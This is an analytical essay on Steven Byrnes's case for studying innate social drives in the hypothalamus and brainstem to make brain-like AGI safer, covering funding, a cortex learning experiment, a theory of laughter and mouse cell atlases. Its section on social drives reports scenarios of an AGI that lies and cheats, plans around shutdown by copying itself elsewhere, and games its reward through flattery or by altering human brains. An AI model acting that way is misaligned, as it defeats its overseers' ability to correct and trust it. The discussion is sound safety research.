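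Someone could roughly estimate how many researchers work on each brain region by sorting several years of published abstracts from Cosyne, the annual conference on computational and systems neuroscience, by region and question. This count would miss researchers who attend meetings on hormones or animal behaviour instead, and it wouldn't identify the best researchers in either field. Citations are a biased measure of quality because papers in crowded fields collect more of them, so the cortex would seem to have the most talented researchers partly because it has the most people.

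ModelDB, a public archive of computational models of neurons and circuits, is the natural source of data on theories. The data would be biased towards detailed simulations of single cells, for which the archive is best known. Someone who proposes an algorithm for learning from rewards may publish the code elsewhere or not at all.

The history of the field gives Byrnes some indirect support. According to Chen and Macosko, neuroscientists spent decades looking in the cortex for the special cell types that would explain human intelligence. Richard Masland, known for cataloguing cells in the retina, guessed that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types, and researchers organised formal efforts to classify them. The greatest variety turned out to be deeper in the brain. Researchers had clearly focused on the cortex because they expected it to be the interesting part, although cataloguing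 cells is a different job from working out algorithms.

### The programmes now aimed at the cortex

Large sums are much easier to find for research on the cortex, and the most striking example comes from Byrnes's employer. Astera (2025) announced a neuroscience programme with more than $600 million over ten years, led by Doris Tsao, who is known for her work on how the brain recognises faces. Her team will record from large numbers of neurons while animals see and do many different things, and look for basic units of thought and the rules that combine them. It will then test these rules by writing artificial patterns of activity into the brain. The programme studies perception, cognition and the brain's internal model of the world, which Byrnes attributes mostly to the cortex.

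Two months later, Astera's co-founder Jed McCaleb committed over $1 billion for the coming decade to building AI on the brain's principles, on top of the $600 million (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). Dileep George, who leads the effort, previously worked at Google DeepMind, and before that he helped develop a theory of how the cortex learns at Numenta, the company Jeff Hawkins co-founded. Of the two teams, his comes closer to seeking a learning rule. It wants to know how a system can keep learning as its surroundings change, and how it can give credit to the right action when rewards are rare.

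Together, that averages about $160 million a year, a little more than the entire $150 million that Marblestone and Payne ask Congress for. Both announcements suggest that systems modelled on the brain would be more naturally aligned with human thinking, but neither mentions the hypothalamus, the brainstem or innate drives. On Byrnes's theory, modelling the cortex alone wouldn't produce that alignment.

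Commercial investors are also interested in the cortex. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Flourish, co-founded by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon, was in talks to raise money from investors including Lux Capital and Google Ventures. The company wants to cut AI's power use by more than 90 percent. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it plans an in-house laboratory to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that many researchers regard as the cortex's repeating unit. The $2.5 billion is the valuation Flourish is seeking, not a research budget, so it isn't directly comparable to Astera's research budget. Still, it suggests that investors see profit in the cortex's design.

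Public funding has also favoured the cortex. The cubic-millimetre map came out of a US intelligence programme called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, which aimed to improve AI by studying the cortex.

By contrast, Chen Institute's *Chen Scholar Yuki Oka receives grant to study innate brain circuits* announced $1.5 million over five years for Oka, a biologist at Caltech. That is $300,000 a year, about one five-hundredth of Astera's yearly average. The comparison is unfair, since Oka's grant is a prize for a single young researcher and Astera's money pays for two research divisions, but no philanthropic programme for drives on Astera's scale seems to exist.

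### A result on how the cortex learns

Research on the cortex is also producing results. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports on an experiment by Mark Harnett's laboratory, published in *Nature* in February 2026, about how the brain decides which cells to change. When a pianist hits a wrong note, some neurons should have been more active and others less, and the brain has to find out which. Most current AI systems solve this problem with backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts it accordingly. Dopamine can't do this by itself because it sends the same signal to large groups of neurons.

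Neuroscientists had trouble finding corrections specific to individual neurons because they didn't know which way any given neuron should change. Harnett's team avoided this problem by choosing the directions themselves. They connected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's brain to a display the mouse could see, and gave it a sugary reward when one set of these neurons became more active and the other set less active. The mice learned the task within a week. Meanwhile Valerio Francioni, the first author, watched the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. The two sets received opposite signals there, and when the team blocked those signals, the mice didn't learn the task.

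Harnett calls this the first biological evidence that signals tailored to particular neurons guide learning in the cortex. It doesn't yet establish the cortex's learning rule. The task was artificial and involved a handful of cells, and Harnett still lists how the cortex learns, and how closely that process resembles backpropagation, as open questions.

The experiment also illustrates Byrnes's complaint. The mice learned because they wanted sugar, and the researchers could take that for granted while they studied what the reward did to the cortex. Other researchers have to explain why a mouse's brain treats sugar as good, and they are even further from explaining why a person's brain treats a friend's relief as good.

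### The research on drives that already exists

Researchers have made progress on the first of those explanations, at least for the body's needs. Chen and Macosko list experiments on rodents in which stimulating particular groups of cells caused thirst, a feeling of needing air, itching or nausea. Oka helped find the thirst cells. Another group of cells, in the brainstem, seems to represent the experience of being isolated from other animals. Byrnes wants this kind of research on where drives come from, and it seems to be becoming more common.

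Hunger is the best-studied drive. Byrnes accepts that there is abundant data on the hypothalamic circuits for hunger, and attributes this to their importance for obesity. Obesity drugs called GLP-1 receptor agonists, which imitate a gut hormone, have added to the interest. Chen and Macosko report that hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem carry the receptor for this hormone, and that the drugs are now showing success against addiction too. So companies have a reason to study drives, but a drug company only needs to know that a molecule reduces appetite and is safe, while someone writing a reward function needs to know how the brain combines the state of the stomach, the time of day and the smell of food into one feeling of hunger.

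Several strong laboratories study social drives. Catherine Dulac at Harvard studies parental care in mice and received a 2021 Breakthrough Prize, one of the richest awards in science, for that work. David Anderson at Caltech and Dayu Lin at New York University study aggression and mating. Anderson's group has also worked with theorists, including Surya Ganguli of Stanford, on a mathematical description of how activity in the hypothalamus tracks a mouse's aggressive state. That collaboration is a fairly prominent exception to the claim about "almost all the best researchers".

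These examples show that serious scientists do study drives, and hunger research attracts a lot of money. The premise is still plausible in a weaker form, because there is no sign of a large programme to find the algorithm behind a social drive, whereas several programmes of that kind exist for the cortex.

### Effort and difficulty

Byrnes also thinks the cortex is objectively easier to understand than the hypothalamus and brainstem. If so, some of the lag is not due to how funding is allocated.

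Since the cortex looks much the same throughout, a discovery about one patch probably applies to much of the rest, which is why Harnett can learn something about the cortex in general from so few neurons. Chen and Macosko describe the steering subsystem as more like the software that handles a country's tax code, with separate rules for separate cases. Understanding thirst helps a researcher rather little in understanding nausea. Chen and Macosko conclude that researchers can't count on shared circuit principles there and will have to characterise thousands of cell types one by one.

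The cells are also few, which makes them hard to study. Chen and Macosko give an example from brain disease. Researchers have firmly established selective losses mainly in two of the steering subsystem's cell groups: the dopamine cells that die in Parkinson's disease and a brainstem group that Alzheimer's disease damages early. Both contain pigment that makes them visible to the naked eye. In a group of a few thousand unpigmented cells, a 30 per cent loss could mean only a few hundred missing cells, too few for the usual counting methods to detect. So these two losses may be the best known because they were the easiest to see.

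The drives that matter for AI safety are human ones. Bazin and colleagues warn that animal research doesn't translate straightforwardly to the human subcortex, and Byrnes worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

We can use invented numbers to illustrate how difficulty affects the gap. Suppose that understanding the cortex's algorithm would take another 3,000 researcher-years, that understanding the social drives would take 6,000, and that 300 researchers are available in all.

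| Researchers on the cortex | Researchers on social drives | Cortex understood after | Drives understood after | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 15 years | 60 years | 45 years |
| 150 | 150 | 20 years | 40 years | 20 years |
| 100 | 200 | 30 years | 30 years | none |

With equal effort, research on the drives still finishes twenty years after research on the cortex. To finish both at the same time, twice as many people have to work on the harder problem. If the 200 cortex researchers keep working on the cortex and a donor hires new people to study the drives, the total studying the drives has to reach 400, four times the present number. This assumes that doubling the staff halves the time, which is optimistic. The example also shows why a finding of equal effort wouldn't refute the premise, because a donor cares about which problem gets solved first, and that also depends on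 how hard each problem is.

The cortex may not be so much easier to understand, though. Byrnes himself estimates that there are probably hundreds of thousands of papers on how it is structured, and researchers still don't agree on its learning rule. After so much work, the remaining problem may be harder than it looks. The hypothalamus's lack of repetition has an advantage too. Its circuits do separate jobs, so a team that wants to understand parental care may not need to understand swallowing or body temperature. If only a few dozen circuits produce the social drives, the relevant task could be much smaller than understanding the whole steering subsystem. Nobody has a list of those circuits yet.

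Hunger is the best available test of how much effort matters, because research on this drive has been well funded. Researchers learned a great deal about it, which suggests that these circuits can be understood reasonably well when people work on them. Hunger is an easy case in some ways, since it is easier to measure how much a mouse has eaten than how much it cares about another mouse. Even so, the funding has mostly produced knowledge of which cells and molecules change appetite, and much less of how the circuit as a whole computes hunger. Funding only more experiments on social drives might likewise lead to more papers on the hypothalamus, with still very few people trying to turn the findings into an algorithm.

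## Whether knowing the circuits of social drives would make brain-like AGI safer

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues for the second premise by imagining that the discoveries come in the wrong order. In his scenario, a research team has worked out how the cortex and its partner regions produce human intelligence. The team has a brain-like AGI running in its laboratory, with obvious ways to make it more powerful. The AGI pursues its reward function, or something close to it, and lies and cheats when that helps, because nothing in the reward function gives it a reason to care about people. The programmers notice this and ask Byrnes what code they should write instead.

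Nobody could answer these questions today. Programmers normally fix a badly behaved learner by switching it off, changing its reward function and training it again. Byrnes writes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that he expects this to fail once a system plans well enough. Such a system would foresee that its programmers might switch it off and would plan around that like any other obstacle, perhaps by behaving well until it had copied itself elsewhere. He also assumes that other groups would build the same thing within a year or two, or even a few months. Neuroscientists couldn't learn much in that time, so the programmers would have to rely on what was already known about social drives.

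The argument depends on that speed. If early brain-like systems stayed weak for ten years, programmers could test thousands of reward functions on them and might find a humane one without any help from neuroscientists. Byrnes thinks his scenario would probably end in human extinction even if he had a good answer, partly because he expects the builders of brain-like AGI to dismiss the danger. But he thinks they might accept this answer. An AGI with the motives of an unusually kind person is an easy idea to explain, and he says he can sometimes win over even people who want AI to move faster.

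He sees one other route to a safe brain-like AGI, which he calls "controlled AGI" in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*. The builders would choose a goal, such as designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and find a way to make the machine pursue it. He recommends working on both routes, since each could use ideas from the other. But he is more hopeful about social drives, because people exist and sometimes behave altruistically, while there is no example of a controlled AGI in nature.

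A child responds to a loving family because of drives it was born with, and programmers would have to build such drives into a brain-like AGI for the same upbringing to work. Byrnes says people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees this way, and that the stories often end with terrible injuries. Upbringing still matters, as the harm that children suffer in very bad orphanages shows. However, a brain-like AGI would keep learning after its upbringing ended, and Byrnes expects its reward function to shape it for longer than its childhood would.

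### A rule for laughter

To build compassion into a reward function, an engineer would need to know which situations trigger the drive, what signals the brain computes from them, and how those signals become attached to things the system learns later. Byrnes's most detailed attempt to work out a social reaction this way is about laughter.

In *A Theory of Laughter*, Byrnes adopts the old idea that laughter is a play signal. Young animals fight and chase each other as practice for real fights, and a signal that means "this is only play" keeps the practice from turning serious. Dogs signal play by lowering their front legs, and rats by chirping too high for people to hear. Byrnes then gives a more exact version of his rule for laughter, in which the hypothalamus and brainstem need some evidence of danger, stronger evidence of safety, and evidence that other people are around. The evidence of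 danger probably comes from the signals that make the heart race, and the evidence of safety from those that calm the body down.

Tickling fits the rule well. An unexpected touch on a vulnerable place such as the neck sets off a startle reaction, but the person doing it is a friend. People can't tickle themselves for the same reason that their own voices don't startle them. When the tickling gets too intense, the danger signal outweighs the safety signal and the person being tickled stops enjoying it. In conversation, embarrassment or a broken taboo can provide the danger signal.

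Byrnes admits that his theory is easy to protect from counterexamples. He says he would answer many of them by pointing out that the rule is simplified, and that readers would be entitled to roll their eyes. He also can't say which neurons carry out the rule, and thinks they are a group that nobody has studied. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that researchers have found these circuits in tickled rats, which is more than Byrnes claims for his own theory. BrainFacts' *No Laughing (Gray) Matter* reports that patients with gelastic epilepsy, whose seizures make them laugh, often have damage in the hypothalamus, but others have it at the front of the frontal or temporal lobes. So the hypothalamus is a reasonable place to look, but the cortex may be involved too.

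### Attaching inborn signals to learned ideas

The rule for laughter uses signals that the brainstem can compute itself, but other social reactions depend on learned concepts, which the genome can't wire up in advance. For example, an acquaintance might make a remark about politics that implies you are stupid. A learning process could connect the remark to an inborn reaction, but it would need a teaching signal that indicates when the connection is right. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this general difficulty the *symbol grounding problem*, and Byrnes treats it as the main puzzle in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*.

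Byrnes's simplest solution is for goslings, which learn to follow whatever large object they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. He suggests that a crude image detector in the brainstem fires when something roughly like a mother is in view, even a boot or a box. The detector sends a teaching signal to one Thought Assessor, a circuit that learns to predict an inborn reaction, and this assessor comes to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. The teaching stops after hour 16, when the assessor recognises one particular goose. Because the assessor's output runs along a fixed connection, an inborn circuit can use it to reward the gosling for staying close. Byrnes offers this as an exercise and says he hasn't read the research on imprinting closely.

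There is better evidence that crude cues can teach sophisticated concepts. Marblestone cites a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, which started with a simple detector for one object making another move. Such events usually involve hands, so the model used them to learn what hands look like. It then inferred where people were looking by assuming that eyes tend to follow hands. The model shows that this method can work, though babies may learn these concepts differently.

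The hardest concept to attach is what somebody else feels. Byrnes thinks the brain gets a first version of this almost automatically, and an example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a creature's brain represents a punch to its own stomach with three learned patterns, one for punching, one for stomachs and one for itself. Its assessor for cringing predicts the cringe by adding up the weights of the active patterns. All weights start at zero, and after each event every active weight moves by one-sixth of the error, which is the actual cringe minus the predicted one. A real punch makes the creature cringe by reflex, which counts as 1, so the first punch raises each weight to 1/6. After many punches the weights settle at 1/3 each, and the prediction is 1.

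Now the creature sees someone punch its friend. The patterns for punching and stomachs are active again, along with a pattern for the friend, which still has a weight of zero. The prediction is 1/3 + 1/3 + 0 = 2/3, so the creature begins to cringe even though it wasn't hit. Byrnes calls this quick, involuntary reaction a *transient empathetic simulation*. It gives the steering subsystem a signal that the friend is in pain, even though that subsystem can't interpret the thought "my friend is in pain".

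But the echo won't last if the learning rule stays the same. No blow landed on the creature, so the reflex counts as 0 and the error is −2/3. Each of the three active weights falls by 1/9. The next time someone punches a friend, the prediction is 2/9 + 2/9 − 1/9 = 1/3, and the time after that it is 1/6. The echo keeps halving until the creature hardly reacts to its friends' suffering. People get somewhat used to other people's pain, but most don't lose the reaction, so something must prevent this. Byrnes's preferred guess is that another assessor, trained on simple cues such as faces and voices, detects when the animal is attending to someone else, and that the steering subsystem sends no correction while this assessor is active. An engineer who left this part out would build a machine whose sympathy wore off, which is a good reason to want the actual circuit as well as a general theory.

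An inborn rule could combine the echo with the creature's mood and how much it likes the other person. For example, when you picture an admired scientist's disappointment in you, the assessors might produce a faint echo of it. Because you think highly of him, the steering subsystem would then return a strong punishment, which you feel as shame. Byrnes finds support for this in his own experience, since he feels guiltiest when he imagines a friend being disappointed. He also gives reasons to think the wish for admiration is inborn. Children want respect from a very young age. Most adults would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admires them than that some obscure official does, even if the official could help them more. And some psychopaths seem to lack the wish entirely. These observations make an inborn drive plausible, but the one about psychopaths is fairly weak evidence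 because people also differ in motives they have learned.

### Recovering a reward function from data

Neuroscientists might hope to infer the reward function directly from data, without a theory of it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues including Marblestone, Payne and Byrnes's critic Zador, assesses this among other ways neuroscience could help. It names three techniques for inferring the brain's loss functions, which are like reward functions except that the learner tries to minimize them. Researchers can train artificial networks on various tasks and see which network's activity looks most like the brain's, compare related species, or use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from an animal's choices the rewards that would explain them.

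The creature with the berries shows why it is hard to work backwards from behavior to a reward function. Under its second reward function, it lost eight points if its companion was still crying. An observer who saw it share every time would learn only that the penalty was more than five points. The exact size matters only when the creature finds a hundred berries and has to choose between eating them all and eating fifty.

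| Penalty for crying | With ten berries | With a hundred berries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Eats all | Eats all |
| 8 | Shares | Eats all |
| 60 | Shares | Shares |

The creatures with penalties of 8 and 60 behave identically until the stakes rise. An AGI would face much higher stakes than any animal in an experiment, so a reward function that only fits the animal's behaviour could fail at those stakes.

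Comparing artificial networks with brains is also difficult. Brain-Score is a public ranking of how closely networks match brain recordings and behaviour. Mineault and colleagues noted in 2024 that the top results for vision had been flat for about six years, although networks had become far better at recognising images. Newer networks may have done better. Vision is also easier to study this way than sympathy, because researchers can show an animal thousands of pictures and have a good idea of what the visual system is for.

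Biological rewards also depend on much that an outside observer can't see. Marblestone's best example in Asterisk is birdsong. A young songbird memorises an adult's song and practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine cells respond to how close each note comes to the memory. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits stop correcting it. So the reward for a note depends on the bird's memory of the song, its brain's comparison of the note with that memory, and who is listening. Food rewards a hungry animal more than a full one, and experiments on mice suggest that company works similarly. The gosling's teaching signal operates for about three hours of its life. The brain may also use many such signals at once. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell that signal to different parts of their learning centre, and Byrnes suspects that the human brain has hundreds or thousands of assessors.

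For these reasons, researchers are unlikely to recover the reward function from behaviour alone. Studying the circuits of the hypothalamus directly could give them more evidence, because a penalty of 8 and a penalty of 60 should look different inside the brain even if the animal shares in both cases.

### Which drives to copy

Anyone who proposes to copy human motives has to explain what to do about the bad ones. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war and favour their own family, race and political side, and that high intelligence doesn't make people good. They recommend copying selected properties of the brain rather than all of it.

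Byrnes gives a more specific list of social drives. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. *Approval Reward* is the same response when the friend is thinking about you, and it makes people take pride in themselves and want to be liked. Each has a reversed version for enemies, which makes people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick a fight. Byrnes would leave both reversed versions out of an AGI. He thinks the circuits for compassion and spite are separate enough that a programmer could turn compassion up and spite down to zero. He expects side effects, which he calls "a bit of a mess", and warns that other kind and unkind drives may be impossible to separate.

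The kind drives are dangerous too. The creature with the berries scored best by sharing only because it had no other way to stop its companion's crying. If it could gag its companion, it would do that and keep all ten berries. Sympathy Reward is harder to cheat because it concerns feelings, but Byrnes thinks a superintelligence with only this drive would strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. He thinks Approval Reward stops people from doing this by making them want to be the kind of person who respects others' wishes.

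Approval Reward can fail too. A machine that wanted admiration could get it by flattery and deception, and a superintelligence could alter human brains so that they admired it more. An AGI would therefore need both rewards in the right proportions. If Sympathy Reward is too strong, the result is the heroin scenario, and if it is too weak, it has no effect. Byrnes argues that some range between these extremes must work, but he doesn't know where it is. This somewhat weakens Premise 2, because even a perfect account of the human circuit would give the proportions that suit a human, which might be wrong for a machine with no body and far more power.

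### Care for weaker beings

People are kindest to those close to them. They farm animals by the billion and rarely consider the welfare of bacteria. An AGI with human social drives might come to regard people the way people regard animals or bacteria.

Byrnes expects sympathy to be triggered by simple inborn detectors for faces, ways of moving, speech and soft touch, rather than by similarity as such. These detectors also respond to charming animals. Programmers could choose the detectors for a machine, using ordinary software that recognises human faces and voices. They would have to avoid making the detectors so broad that the AGI spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Better detectors wouldn't solve another problem, which is that feeling for someone who suffers is unpleasant, so people often shut the sufferer out without quite deciding to. A machine with Sympathy Reward would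 have the same incentive.

A mother's care for her baby is one natural case of a powerful creature caring reliably for a weak one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has recently become more hopeful about AI because a baby can strongly control its far more capable mother. Marblestone calls the idea "wacky-sounding" but thinks Byrnes's framework could turn it into real, if speculative, research. Maternal care is a better model than ordinary friendship for how AI could care about people, although it evolved for mothers' own young.

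Human-like decency also might not survive great power. Byrnes is unusually scrupulous about honesty, yet he notices that thinking about lying makes him picture getting caught. A superintelligence might be able to plan lies that nobody could discover. If human decency depends on some small chance of exposure, it would disappear in such a machine. Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time. He points out, against this worry, that people try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, who can't catch them. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed sane and humble.

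Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in a particular way. A man may take pride in knowing about wine because his friends admire such knowledge, or because he loves wine and came to admire people who share his interest. Byrnes trusts the second kind of pride more. He thinks his own honesty grew this way from an inborn dislike of feeling confused, and he would like to give an AGI the same dislike, hoping it would come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. The mechanism depends on a kind of "cross-talk" between thoughts that he can't yet explain, and most of the evidence is one person's introspection. Research on real circuits could make a big difference because it might show whether human honesty needs the occasional risk of exposure.

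### Minds outside the human range

Marblestone concedes in Asterisk that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself "might not generalize to steering an artificial superintelligence". Byrnes agrees that there is no guarantee. People won't be able to predict an AGI's behaviour just by looking at humans, because it will have had a different childhood and perhaps ten times as many neurons, and because neuroscientists may understand only the fifth of the circuitry that produces most social behaviour. Its builders would need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to form moral intuitions, which Byrnes says nobody has written yet. He also sees no clear link between intelligence and goodness in people, and contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was by all accounts kind, with the physicist William Shockley, who he thinks was not.

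Byrnes describes a dilemma, which he has not solved, that shows why a machine that keeps learning is especially hard to design. If the steering subsystem keeps correcting an assessor for honesty throughout the AGI's life, the AGI will eventually invent something that makes the correction signal differ from real honesty, and it will learn to satisfy the signal. If the corrections stop after a while, as they do for the gosling, the AGI's understanding of the world will change until the old lesson no longer means what it did. A frozen assessor works for a goose because its mother looks much the same all its life.

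For these reasons he would not currently use human-like drives to make an AGI that runs the world. His favourite plan is an AGI that wants to understand the dangers of superintelligence and tell people what it finds, leaving the decisions to them. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but likes the others even less. So knowing the circuits would be useful mainly because the alternative is a machine with no social motives at all. Partial knowledge could still do harm if it persuaded a cautious team to switch on a system it would otherwise have kept off.

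### If language models reach general intelligence first

All of this concerns brain-like machines. Byrnes thinks that language models won't become AGI, and his test case is whether they could found a company and grow it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. He writes that today's models fall "wildly, comically short" of this. He also thinks that their fairly good behaviour is little evidence of how brain-like AGI would behave, because learning by imitation makes language models easier to align and also limits what they can work out for themselves.

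As of October 2026, language models can do much longer tasks than they could a year or two ago. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. The true figure may be higher, since METR considers its tests unreliable beyond that length. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. People still had to intervene in more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). These systems are still a long way from running a company alone for years, but Byrnes's claim that they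 will never get there looks less likely to be right than it did.

Marblestone concedes in Asterisk that the theory would be of little use if Byrnes is wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the IFP proposal, which applies the theory to present systems. In the proposal, he and Payne criticise reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to people's ratings of its answers. They think this trains outward behaviour but seems to leave hidden goals untouched, and they compare the result to a sociopath who can pass as cooperative. An atlas of mammals' steering circuits, they write, would give AI laboratories a "reference design" for better motives. In the fourth year of their programme, they would invite alignment researchers to a public event to search the maps for useful circuits.

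The Asterisk version is more careful, because Thought Assessors solve a problem specific to a brain with inborn drives and learned concepts. A language model learns about kindness from human writing, so its builders can already refer to kindness in plain words. They still have to make the model care about it, and here the IFP version has a point. Companies now train language models partly by trial and error with rewards, and the more of the models' ability comes from that training, the more the choice of reward matters. Ideas from the brain, such as using several rewards that check one another, could help with that choice. But an engineer could try that idea now without a wiring map, and neither text cites an experiment in which a reward rule taken from an animal improved a language model's behavior.

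## What cell atlases of the hypothalamus and brainstem show

Even if a humane reward function would make a brain-like AGI safer, researchers would still need to learn how the brain computes one. The third premise is that cell atlases, wiring maps and studies of neuropeptides can show this. Cell atlases are the furthest along. In December 2023, several teams published catalogues of cell types across the whole mouse brain, and most of the types were in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

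### How researchers make a cell atlas

Almost every cell in an animal carries the same genes, but different types of cell use different ones. A cell that uses a gene makes RNA copies of it, so researchers can sort cells into types by counting their RNA molecules. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) used this method on 92 pieces of tissue from 55 mice.

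The researchers froze the brains, cut out the pieces by hand, broke the cells open with detergent and kept only the nuclei, because pulling brain tissue apart often damages whole neurons. A machine then put each nucleus into its own droplet and attached a barcode to all the RNA inside. By reading the RNA together with the barcodes, the researchers got a table with a row for each nucleus and a column for each gene. After they removed damaged nuclei and droplets that held two nuclei, about 4.4 million nuclei were left, typically with about 4,900 RNA molecules each.

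Next, a program grouped nuclei with similar gene use. For each nucleus it found the 50 most similar others, then linked pairs of nuclei whose lists of neighbours overlapped. The strength of a link is the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two nuclei share 30 neighbours, their lists contain 70 different nuclei, so the link is 30/70, or about 0.43. If they share only 5, it is 5/95, or about 0.05. The program cut this network where the links were weak and repeated the procedure within each piece, stopping when it could no longer find at least three genes that set a new group apart from neighbouring groups. This gave 4,998 clusters, 97 per cent of them neurons.

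Researchers can't tell exactly where in the brain a loose cell nucleus came from, so atlas makers also measure RNA in slices of intact tissue. Langlieb and colleagues laid thin slices of another mouse's brain on a surface covered with tiny beads that capture RNA from the tissue. They located 1,937 clusters by working out which mix of clusters best explained the RNA on each bead. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, imaged about 10 million cells in four mice, using a microscope and fluorescent probes that stick to the RNA of more than 1,100 chosen genes.

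### Where the types are

Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, worked mostly with whole cells. They collected 7 million from 317 mice, kept the best 4 million and sorted them into 5,322 clusters. Zhang and colleagues matched their imaged cells to these same clusters, so their figure of more than 5,000 types is not an independent estimate. The figure from Langlieb and colleagues is independent and only 6 per cent lower. That is reassuring, though the two teams could still have drawn the boundaries between types differently.

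Yao and colleagues also grouped their clusters into 338 broader subclasses. The table gives their counts of neuron types by region, with percentages calculated from totals of 5,205 neuronal clusters and 315 neuronal subclasses. The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because some types belong to two groups.

| Group of neurons | Clusters | Share | Subclasses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
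| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and smell areas | 517 | 10% | 38 | 12% |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and pallidum | 1,051 | 20% | 52 | 17% |
| Hypothalamus and parts of the amygdala | 1,404 | 27% | 73 | 23% |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and its small neighbour, the habenula | 148 | 3% | 10 | 3% |
| Midbrain and hindbrain, with the cerebellum's inhibitory neurons | 2,471 | 47% | 159 | 50% |

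The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain groups together have nearly three quarters of the neuron types. The cortex and closely related structures are 4 to 15 times larger than any other major structure, and Yao and colleagues sampled far more cells there, so a lack of cortical data doesn't explain the difference. If anything, they may have missed types in the brainstem, because its large neurons break easily. They added cell nuclei from those regions to partly make up for this.

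The division doesn't match Byrnes's two subsystems exactly. He puts most of the amygdala in the learning subsystem, but some of its neurons are so similar to hypothalamic neurons that Yao and colleagues grouped them together. The thalamus fits his theory better, since he counts it in the learning subsystem and it has few cell types.

Different cell types also intermingle closely in the deep regions. Zhang and colleagues counted the subclasses among each cell's 50 nearest neighbours and found the most in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus. Yet Yao and colleagues found more clusters in a single area of the cortex than in many of the small nuclei of these regions. These findings are compatible because the two teams counted at different levels of detail and over different distances.

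### The claim about scaling

The article by Chen and Macosko, a preprint from February 2026, offers an explanation for this pattern. They compare the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of types there, and describe the relation as a power law:

number of types = constant × (number of neurons)ᵇ

The exponent b determines how quickly new types appear as regions get larger. A region with ten times as many neurons as another would have about 1.3 times as many types if the exponent were 0.1, and about 16 times as many if it were 1.2. Chen and Macosko say the exponent is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. In the text they give no values, only the descriptions "much lower" and "much higher".

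They argue that a learning region improves by adding more copies of the same parts, much as an artificial neural network improves with more parameters. The human cortex grew to twice the size of the chimpanzee's in about 6 million years, which they think was possible because evolution only had to make more of the same cells. A steering region handles hundreds of separate problems, and each may need its own circuit with its own cells. They therefore interpret the many cell types deep in the brain as implementing a large inborn reward function, along with innate reflexes and behaviours.

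Part of the difference in exponents follows from how anatomists divide the brain. If a deep region has 100,000 neurons of 100 types, with 50 types found only in one half and 50 only in the other, an anatomist could treat the halves as separate regions of 50,000 neurons and 50 types each. Doubling the neurons then doubles the types, which is an exponent of 1. If the same 100 types were spread evenly, as they more or less are in the cortex, each half would have all 100 and the exponent would be 0. So a gap between the exponents is mostly another form of a finding Yao and colleagues had already reported in 2023, that deep types tend to stay in one small place while cortical types are widespread. An exponent above 1 would be a stronger finding, because large deep regions would then have more types per neuron than small ones. But without a value and a margin of error, readers can't tell how far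 above 1 it is.

The article has not passed peer review, and it isn't independent support for Byrnes. Chen and Macosko thank him for the idea of the subsystems, for long discussions and for help during the writing, and they thank Marblestone for conversations. The counts of cell types in their plot come from the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues, a project that Chen and Macosko led. The independent evidence comes from Yao and colleagues, who found a similar pattern with different mice and different software. Their result supports the claim that the deep regions have more cell types, but not the claim that these types make up a reward function.

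### Other explanations for the counts

The number of clusters in an atlas depends partly on the rule for when to stop splitting them. In *Spatial atlas of the mouse central nervous system at molecular resolution*, Shi, He and colleagues (2023) sorted 1.09 million cells into just 230 types. Yao and colleagues warn that some of their own clusters may not be true cell types. They also found that clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain differ from each other in fewer genes than cortical clusters do, so a stricter rule might merge many of them. That finding fits poorly with Chen and Macosko's description of the deep types as "highly discrete".

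However, the table suggests that the basic pattern doesn't depend on how finely neurons are divided into types. The groups for the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have about 74 per cent of the neuron types whether we count clusters or subclasses, although there are about 16 times as many clusters. The absolute number depends much more on this choice, so "5,000 types" doesn't mean there are 5,000 separate inborn rules.

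Some clusters could also be temporary states of a single cell type. Langlieb and colleagues say researchers need samples from different times of day, and from animals facing different challenges, to find out which clusters are fixed and which change with experience. Yao and colleagues tested time of day and found it had little effect on their classification. Hunger, fear or the birth of pups could still affect it, and the hypothalamus is a likely place for such effects.

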